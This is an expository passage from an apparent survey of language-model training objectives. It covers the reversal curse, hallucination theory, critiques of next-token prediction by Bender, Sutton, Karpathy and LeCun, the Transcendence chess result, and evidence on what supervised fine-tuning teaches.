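A later experiment contradicts Nie and colleagues' claim that LLaDA breaks the reversal curse. In *DiffER* (2026), He, Wei and colleagues continued LLaDA's training on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B" and then trained it to answer questions in that direction. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 47% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25% of the time.

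Direction alone can't explain this drop. "Whose child is A?" also asks for the parent, but the model's accuracy on it was only 24%. The model had apparently come to depend on the wording of its training questions, so the 47% may understate how well it could retrieve the reversed fact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of the masked objective helps. They trained models on most facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and tested them on facts shown in only one direction. They compared ordinary next-token prediction, masking, and a hybrid in which the model first reads a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, such as "___ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and then predicts the complete sentence from left to right. The table gives accuracy on the reversed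 questions.

| Test | Next-token | Masked | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, both masked and hybrid training fell to 0%. A model apparently has to be trained to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the title of her film before it can answer a question that requires that name. Neither a different loss nor two-way attention is necessary, because the hybrid keeps the next-token loss and the causal mask and works by changing what the model can see when it predicts the name. The masked column is harder to interpret because its results for the nonsense words and celebrities come from BERT, an older and smaller model than the Gemma models in the other two columns.

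Even the models that answered correctly seemed to store each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and that a linear probe could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The two directions could still be linked in a more complicated way.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, give an explanation that relies more on architecture. They point out that filling in "___ is knowledge" is different from filling in "knowledge is ___", because the known word is on the other side. The masked objective alone doesn't explain why training on one should help with the other.

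In a one-layer model, they show that the word "knowledge" contributes α × Y to the score for "power". Y is how strongly "knowledge" supports "power", and α is the attention weight from the blank to "knowledge". In designs that encode only the relative positions of words, position affects α but not Y. Training with the blank at the front therefore increases the same Y that the model uses when the blank is at the end.

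This shared storage seems to conflict with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. But the proof covers only one layer, and Jeon and colleagues don't expect the same sharing in models that encode absolute positions, as BERT does. Whichever account is right for large models, masking improves retrieval partly because of the architecture used with it.

### Prediction and feedback in the same small network

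All of these objectives train a model to reproduce text. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tested an objective that does not. They trained three two-layer transformers of identical design on a small artificial language. One predicted the next token, one learned from feedback to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and one did both.

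All three models learned their tasks. The prediction model produced grammatical new sentences 91% of the time, the feedback model judged every test sentence correctly, and the combined model scored 96% and 97% on the two tasks. To compare what the models had learned, the researchers measured the distance between each model's activations for every pair of sentences, then correlated these distances across models. The correlation between the prediction and feedback models was only about 0.08 in both hidden layers. The combined model correlated more strongly with the feedback model (0.36 and 0.54) than with the prediction model (0.30 and 0.27).

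When Yang and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points, runs with the same objective had average correlations of at least 0.7. The correlation of 0.08 between models with different objectives is much lower, so the training objective mattered far more than the starting weights.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, as the researchers warn, because the models also differed in their inputs and in the information they received about correct answers. The prediction model, for example, received no information about which sentences were wrong. A two-layer network trained on an invented grammar also differs greatly from a large language model, whose developers add feedback after extensive pretraining instead of starting with it.

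### Accuracy on probable and improbable answers

Because nobody can retrain a commercial model with a different objective to see what changes, researchers have looked for behaviors that next-token prediction would explain. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) predicted that language models would be sensitive to the probability of an answer even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. For example, reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether the result is an ordinary sentence or a meaningless string.

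In the original tests, models reversed lists of words more accurately when the result was a probable sequence. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the test with o1, an early OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. Across four tasks, including simple ciphers and Pig Latin, o1 was still substantially more accurate when the right answer was probable text. It was sometimes better at common versions of a task than at rare ones, but this effect was weaker than in earlier models. Developers have released much stronger reasoning models since then, so the size of these effects in current systems is uncertain.

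This pattern is what one would expect from pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Which answers are probable depends on the training text, and there was no comparison model trained on the same text with another objective. Favoring probable answers is also a reasonable strategy for any system that makes mistakes. Someone who deciphers a message as "the cat sat on the mqt" will correct the last word to "mat", which helps if the message is ordinary English and hurts if it really contains "mqt". A model that deciphered every letter reliably would not need to guess, so the effect reflects both a preference for likely text and an imperfect procedure for the task.

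### Why pretraining produces false statements

Base models also produce plausible false statements, usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if every statement in the training text were true.

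The argument begins with the fact that recognising a true statement is, in a sense, easier than producing one, because any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If no classifier can tell a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates, a model that generates birthdays must also make mistakes.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method from Alan Turing. In a large random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all.

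Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on N such examples satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples that appear only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. Suppose s is 20% and δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5%, so the model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million examples this minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it falls to zero. The paper also proves that some calibrated model comes close to the minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.1% for 100 million examples.

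The objective has its effect through δ, which is measured over all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. δ is the difference between how often real text contains these answers and how often the model produces them. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues showed that removing such a difference lowers the loss, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

A model could avoid errors by saying "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. But obituaries and biographies usually give a date, so such a model would fit them badly and have a large δ. The loss is lower if the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. That distribution accurately expresses ignorance, but if the system draws one date from it and prints it, the date will almost always be wrong.

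This result isolates a different part of the objective from the star-graph experiments. The limit comes from the goal of matching the distribution of the text, together with gaps in the data. It doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting text from left to right, so a diffusion model that fitted the text equally well would face the same limit.

The limit also has a narrow scope. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the earlier limit gives no information once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, although a further assumption removes this restriction.

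Many false statements therefore need another explanation. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3", even though the answer can be worked out from the question. They attribute this to a poor model for the task, partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts correctly.

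Post-training can teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated, so the theorem does not make errors inevitable after post-training either. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how models are tested. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

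## Whether a predictor of human text can learn more than imitation

Pretraining pushes a model to match what people have written, including their mistakes. Critics argue, for different reasons, that the best such a model could achieve is a perfect imitation of those people. Some say that text lacks the connection to the world that gives words their meaning. Others say that a system that only predicts never finds out what works, because it never acts. Yann LeCun argues that tokens are the wrong thing to predict.

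### Meaning and the octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known version of the argument about meaning, that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the text itself. The paper defines meaning as the relation between a piece of text and what its writer intends to communicate.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help,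 because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and others took a similar view in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to what they mean, and argued that readers supply the meaning themselves.

The bear is the weaker part of the story. The octopus fails partly because it has seen only one pair of people's messages, which never covered bears or weapons. The web covers both at length, and a current assistant will readily suggest what to do with the sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that a useful answer doesn't show understanding, but then their argument depends on defining meaning as a relation between words and intentions. Under that definition, training data that contain only words do not contain meaning. A learner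 may still be able to infer something about the intentions from the words, just as geologists work out the Earth's layers from seismograph traces that contain no rock.

A critic could answer that geologists already know what rock is, while the octopus has no comparable knowledge to start from. This is the grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language can only move from symbols to other symbols.

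For decades, many linguists made a similar claim about grammar, that nobody could learn its rules from data alone. Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that a statistical model could rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as no closer to English than the same words in reverse. However, Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on text in which subjects stand next to their verbs still make subject and verb agree when many words separate them. That is good evidence against the linguists' claim, but it doesn't settle the question of meaning, because grammar is a property of form.

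### How a model's words might refer to things

Replies to the grounding problem depend on what gives words their meaning. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory in the 1970s that a name refers to a person because of a chain of use going back to when the person was given the name. A speaker needs very little knowledge to join the chain. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to talk about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer in the same way, because its training text is full of names that already belong to such chains.

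Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name as others had used it, and it isn't clear that a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several responses to this problem. Koch thinks a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on a name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald treat models as a cultural technology whose words inherit their meaning from human text, but they acknowledge a difficulty with names that a model invents, such as names for the parts of a picture it draws with keyboard characters, because the model can't have inherited those names from anyone.

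These replies may succeed without settling the main dispute. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, then a real parrot that has learned to say "Feynman" may also refer to Feynman. Reference that requires so little does not show that a model understands what it writes.

Conceptual-role theories make the stronger claim that a concept's meaning comes from its place in a network of inferences. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models seem to learn such networks, and that a link to an object can't be essential to meaning, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something without one. Text provides rich evidence of how people connect concepts. But Millière and Buckner note that the philosopher Ned Block's standard version of the theory requires the network to link sensory input to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.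 It is also unclear whether statistical associations amount to inferences or only resemble them.

Other philosophers look at the model's internal states. They generally expect a representation to carry information about something and the system to use that information. The internal board in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of game moves, arguably meets both conditions. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If both flies and bees trigger a cell in a frog's brain, one could say the cell correctly detects "fly or bee". Calling its response to a bee a mistake requires a reason to think the cell is *for* detecting flies, and the usual reason is that evolution selected it for that.

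Training is also a process of selection, so it could give a model's states a function in the same way. But next-token prediction selects states for tracking text, not for tracking the world. A state that tracks Sherlock Holmes's address lowers the loss just as a state that tracks the prime minister's does, even though Holmes is fictional. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can give states the function of tracking the world. That seems plausible where people reward answers for being true, but raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

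Researchers can test whether a particular error comes from a mistaken internal state. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. They can check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural, change the activations so that the probe classifies it as singular, and see whether the verb becomes singular too. If it does, the error probably came from a false internal record, which a system that only joined words together would not have.

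### Goals and correction from the world

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, has a different objection. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people, and that people are the ones who have a model of the world. He said a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

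Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal, because it changes nothing outside the predictor. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has no ground truth to check its knowledge against. He adds that a model can't really be surprised, because an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change it.

Patel objected that next-token prediction is predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to what it says.

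His reply describes an assistant in use better than it describes pretraining. A base model learns to predict both sides of a recorded conversation, including how people respond. Much of its training text also records what happened in the world. A laboratory report gives the temperature at which a sample melted, and a post on a programming forum gives a command and the error message the computer returned. If the model gave the recorded result a low probability, its loss is higher, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

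This correction is second-hand, though. People chose the experiments, decided which results to write down and sometimes copied them incorrectly. During pretraining, the model can't run another experiment to check an uncertain result or observe the consequences of its own actions. So Sutton is right that pretraining lacks something, but his claim that there is "no ground truth" is too strong.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. They think it probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people have already written. They also say that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve a strong system.

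Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human thought can inherit its mistakes. A system trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thoughts of people 300 years ago might explain it with Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such testing, Silver and Sutton write, even a sophisticated system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

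A predictor of human text can learn patterns that its writers never noticed and still repeat their theories. Babylonian scribes believed that eclipses were messages from the gods, but they also recorded the dates, which follow a cycle of about 18 years. A good predictor of their tablets would have to learn the cycle, whatever the scribes believed. If asked why an eclipse happens, it would still mention the gods, because that is how the scribes' text would continue.

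Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from what they call grounded rewards, signals that come from the consequences of an action. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. If the reward comes only from the expert's opinion, the system can't discover recipes that the expert undervalues.

They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is an impressive example of learning beyond the human data, but AlphaProof began with imitation, and mathematics may be a special case. When Patel brought up the Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics was different because it involves working out the consequences of given assumptions,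 while the physical world has to be learned.

### Models that stop learning

Part of Sutton's complaint is that a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, however many conversations it has. Patel pointed out that models do adapt within a conversation, for example by switching to another approach when the first is failing, but Sutton doesn't regard that as enough.

Sutton explained why in Sequoia Capital's 2026 conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, with Javed, his former student and the co-founder of his company, Oak Lab. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so all knowledge is a rough approximation that the mind must keep adjusting to its current situation. Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years some learn to walk again by watching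 their feet.

This is a serious limitation of current models, but the prediction objective doesn't cause it. A developer could keep training a model on every new conversation with the same cross-entropy loss. Javed described the obstacle as catastrophic forgetting, in which an update from a single example damages what the network already knows. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gets around this for its autocomplete model by collecting data from many users before each update. Sutton thinks a better algorithm could solve the problem by learning a separate step size for each weight and regularly adding new units with random weights.

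Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the big disagreement is about not letting models learn afterwards. Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that skilful use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". These remarks are much milder than the title of his interview with Patel, which called language models a dead end.

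### Imitation as a starting point

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees with much of what Sutton says about language models but draws a different conclusion. Sutton cites animals as proof that a mind can learn from experience alone, but Karpathy (2025) argues in *Animals vs Ghosts* that animals don't learn this way. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random. Most of that ability comes from evolution. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on a great many internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

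The other standard proof is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, whose training began with them. Karpathy answers that Go is a simple, closed environment and that it is hard to see how to set up messy reality in the same way.

In the interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy told Patel about his work on an early OpenAI project to train agents by reward alone to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, whose first attempts sometimes succeed. This is a strong practical reply to Sutton, though it shows only that imitation is a useful start, not that it is the best one. Sutton warns about what happens later. He says that AI researchers who build in human knowledge have always become attached to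 it and have lost to methods that depend on computation alone.

Patel pointed out that the genome mostly supplies a way of learning, not the knowledge itself, which Scott Alexander had conceded was a weakness in his own comparison with evolution. Karpathy agreed and replied that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds general circuits for tasks such as picking up a pattern from the prompt. He suspects that the knowledge limits models, because they rely on it too much and do badly on anything unlike the internet. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody has shown that this core can be separated cleanly from the knowledge.

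Patel came back to the dispute that October in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. The mathematics supports this up to a point. Suppose a model draws a token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the real text. Its expected reward is q, the probability it gave the real token, and

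slope of q = q × slope of log q

On any single token, the reward and the cross-entropy loss push the weights in the same direction, but when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, the reward pushes only a hundredth as hard. They also favour different models across many texts. If 60% of texts have "dog" and 40% have "cat", cross-entropy is lowest for a model that reproduces those percentages, while the reward is highest for one that always writes "dog". Both signals come from matching someone's text, not from any effect of the model's choice, so the comparison doesn't address Sutton's main point.

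### Copying without a motive

Language models imitate in a way that people can't. In Sutton's example, a child who hears the word "Paris" learns what the right sound is, but nobody can tell the child how to move their tongue and vocal cords to produce it. Javed added that copying someone else's movements exactly would produce a different sound, because no two bodies are the same. A language model, by contrast, both reads and writes tokens, so every word it observes is also an exact example of what to output. Karpathy compares this to operating an animal by remote control, and agrees with Sutton that animals almost never learn that way.

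Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in 2025 and 2026 that pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into model behaviour. A base model that gets better at predicting angry replies to rude messages also becomes more likely to write them. A person who watches someone lose their temper, by contrast, may get better at predicting outbursts without becoming more likely to have one, because people copy what they see only when they have some reason to.

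Byrnes infers that language models get their human-like habits, including the decent ones, from this kind of copying. He expects more powerful systems to learn mainly by reinforcement and planning, as he thinks brains do, and warns that they would not inherit those habits. His description of pretraining seems right, at least for a base model. His forecast is much less certain, because it depends on which methods developers use next, and they currently apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from human text.

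His point also counts against a simple reading of "imitation". The same weights can produce an angry reply or a calm one, depending on the text so far. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a range of people and learns the circumstances in which each of them says what they say.

### Predicting abstract states

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2022 that general intelligence requires giving up token-by-token prediction. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder s, turns what the system has observed, x, into a list of numbers. It does the same for what happens next, y. A second network, g, then tries to predict the numbers for y from the numbers for x:

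loss = ‖g(s(x)) − s(y)‖²

A JEPA is attractive because its encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In a video of a car driving past a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a system that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves. A JEPA can represent the car's position and ignore the leaves. However, it needs a safeguard, because an encoder that produced the same numbers for every input would have zero loss without learning anything.

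The argument is stronger for video than for text, because writers have already left out much of the irrelevant detail that a camera records. Some waste remains, since a language model has to divide its probability between "big" and "large" even when the choice doesn't matter. But small details in text can also matter a great deal, such as a digit in a sum or a "not" in a contract, and an encoder that is free to discard details may discard those. A model that predicts tokens can also use abstract internal states to do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represented possible rhymes before it wrote the line that ended with one.

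By 2026 the choice looked less stark than LeCun's original proposal suggested. A world model, in the usual technical sense, predicts how a state changes after an action. A language model does this in a very limited way, because its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and the result is always certain. Researchers have also built methods between next-token prediction and JEPA, including multi-token prediction and the next-latent method that solved nearly all of the star graphs.

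The main obstacle to going beyond text is data. The internet supplies trillions of tokens that need no labels, while recordings that pair actions with their physical consequences are much scarcer. The transformer was also designed around discrete tokens and may not suit continuous states as well. These problems help explain why developers still start with text, but they don't show that LeCun is wrong about where the field should end up.

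### How an imitator can beat its sources

A model trained only to predict what people do can outperform everyone who produced its training data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess. The effect depends on averaging out people's errors.

Suppose a game has three kinds of position, each with four legal moves, and each of three players understands a different kind. Players always find the best move in the kind they understand, and pick at random in the other two, where they find the best move 25% of the time. A model learns to predict games in which each player is equally likely to appear in any position. The table shows how often each player and the model choose the best move.

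| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ben | 25% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Carla | 25% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Model, sampling as trained | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model, most probable move only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In position 1, the perfect predictor gives the best move the average of the three players' probabilities, (100 + 25 + 25)/3 = 50%. It gives each of the other moves about 17%. If it draws moves from these probabilities, it plays exactly as well as the players do on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of model can never beat the best of its sources. Write R for average performance and f₁ to fₖ for the k players. Then

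R(model) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

because an average can't be larger than its largest member.

Lowering the temperature improves the model's play without further training. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the best move from 50% to 75%. Near zero, the model always plays its most probable move. It then plays as well as each player in the kind of position that player understands, and better than that player in the other two kinds. This works like a vote in which the move with the most votes wins. In position 1, Anna votes for the best move, while Ben and Carla spread their votes evenly over all four moves. The best move can win with much less than half the votes because it only needs more than each alternative.

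The errors cancel here because the players make different mistakes, but voting strengthens a mistake that they share. For example, if all three players fall into a trap 70% of the time, find the best move 20% of the time and play each of two other moves 5% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of falling into the trap to 92% and lowers the chance of the best move to about 7%. For the same reason, lowering the temperature of a model trained on ancient text would make it even more likely to repeat the claims about spirits.

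Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The models saw only the moves and the final result. Each model's training data excluded games with players rated above a set limit, and the researchers measured its strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached roughly 1500 (a separate analysis put the 1000 model at about 1450). They exceeded their rating limits only at low temperatures.

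The gain came from a few critical positions. Compared with sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, the low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish ranked best 30% of the time instead of 23%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

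The model trained on data capped at 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players may make the same mistakes as each other.

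That explanation is reasonable, but three chess models can't establish it. A network of this size that is never shown the board might be unable to play much above a rating of 1500 whatever games it trains on, which would produce the same pattern. A simple simulation with five artificial experts provides better evidence, because the researchers could vary the experts' disagreement directly. The model beat the best expert when disagreement was high and the temperature was low.

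The proof that unsharpened imitation can't outperform the best expert also assumes that every expert is equally likely to appear in every situation, which isn't true of real text. If Anna played only position 1, Ben only position 2 and Carla only position 3, a perfect imitator would find the best move every time without any change in temperature. Doctors write most of the medical literature and lawyers most of the law reports, so a model that only imitated each group on its own subject would know more than any one person.

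Zhang and colleagues claim only to have shown that their models remove errors. Their results give no evidence that the models find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. The move a model ranks highest has to be one that people already play more often than any particular alternative. AlphaZero's new strategies in chess and Go, which Silver and Sutton cite, did not come from picking the moves that humans play most often.

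### Limits in principle and limits of present systems

Bender and Koller's argument is about what any system could, in principle, learn from text alone. It depends heavily on their definition of meaning, so model performance can neither refute nor confirm it. Sutton's point that a predictor doesn't see the results of its own actions is also a matter of principle, but it applies only to pretraining, and developers can add training that provides those results.

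His complaint about fixed weights and the worry that human data will run out both concern present systems. LeCun frames his argument around what general intelligence requires, but it rests mostly on efficiency, and an inefficient method can still be capable. Byrnes describes how present models acquire their behaviour and predicts that later models will acquire it differently.

The chess result shows that an imitator can be better than every one of its sources, because people's separate errors cancel out and their knowledge adds up. Prediction alone can correct an error that all the sources share only if the text also records evidence against it, as the Babylonian tablets did. Otherwise, someone or something has to collect that evidence.

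## Supervised fine-tuning: the same loss on different data

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective almost unchanged. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to predict each answer one token at a time. They usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the loss. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens, the loss is

L(q) = −E[ (1/m) · Σ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

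The average now runs over answers instead of whole documents, and training starts from a model that can already predict text well.

The starting point matters because training pushes a correct token's score up most strongly when the model gave that token a low probability. A language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability q, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − q).

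Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the example answer is "The capital is Paris." A base model might be likely to continue with another quiz question, and so give "The" a probability of only 2%. The loss on that token is then 3.9 nats, and the push on its score is 0.98. After "The capital is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 95%, so the loss is 0.05 nats and the push is also 0.05. Nearly all of the training signal therefore goes into getting the model to answer the question, rather than into teaching it the fact.

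If the model didn't know the fact, it would give the last word a low probability too, and training with the same loss would teach it the fact. The objective therefore allows fine-tuning to teach content as well as form. How much content the model learns depends on what the examples contain and what it could already predict.

### The claim that fine-tuning teaches form

The best-known argument that supervised fine-tuning plays a limited role is in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that models acquire almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) then teaches them which formats to use when interacting with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

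"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers totalling about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, so for prompts like these, careful selection mattered more than quantity. LIMA could also hold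 a conversation, although none of its 1,000 examples contained one.

Zhou and colleagues found that a lower loss on held-out examples didn't correlate with better answers from LIMA. They therefore saved several versions of the model during training and chose one by hand, based on their answers to 50 other prompts.

LIMA is good evidence that a base model can become a passable assistant with very little data. It is weaker evidence that the change was superficial, because a small dataset can have large effects. The workers' preferences between answers are also only an indirect test of knowledge or reasoning.

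Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change more directly. They had the tuned model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base version the preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. It ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

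The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Words that conveyed facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds, mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The models also differed more at the start of an answer than later. Lin and colleagues found similar results for two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had received only supervised fine-tuning.

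These percentages make the change look smaller than it is, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. Choosing "cannot" instead of "can" changes one token and turns help into a refusal, but the two models may then agree on every later word. In an extreme case, the star-graph puzzle, a model that can only guess the first step will agree on every later token with a model that solves the puzzle, provided someone supplies the right first step.

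A second experiment avoids this problem by having the base model write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues put three fixed examples and some general instructions before each question, without changing any weights. On 1,000 varied instructions, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b. The comparison covered qualities such as clarity, factual accuracy, engagement and safety. So for this kind of question, the base models already had most of what they needed to act as assistants.

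### Where more examples keep helping

The results are different for mathematics. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8k, a collection of school maths problems. On new GSM8k problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers using the prompt from the LIMA experiment, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for evidence based on preferences, at least when a language model is the judge, because the judge may prefer a wrong answer that is more polished than the correct one.

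They also varied the number of examples, from none up to 10,000 for some tasks, with models from the Llama and Mistral families. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. Such a curve can't continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%, but it showed little sign of the early plateau that the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest.

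Learning the format of a maths solution could itself improve a model's answers, because writing out the steps helps. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This is good evidence that the additional examples taught the model more than format, though they might have made it use an existing ability more reliably rather than creating a new one.

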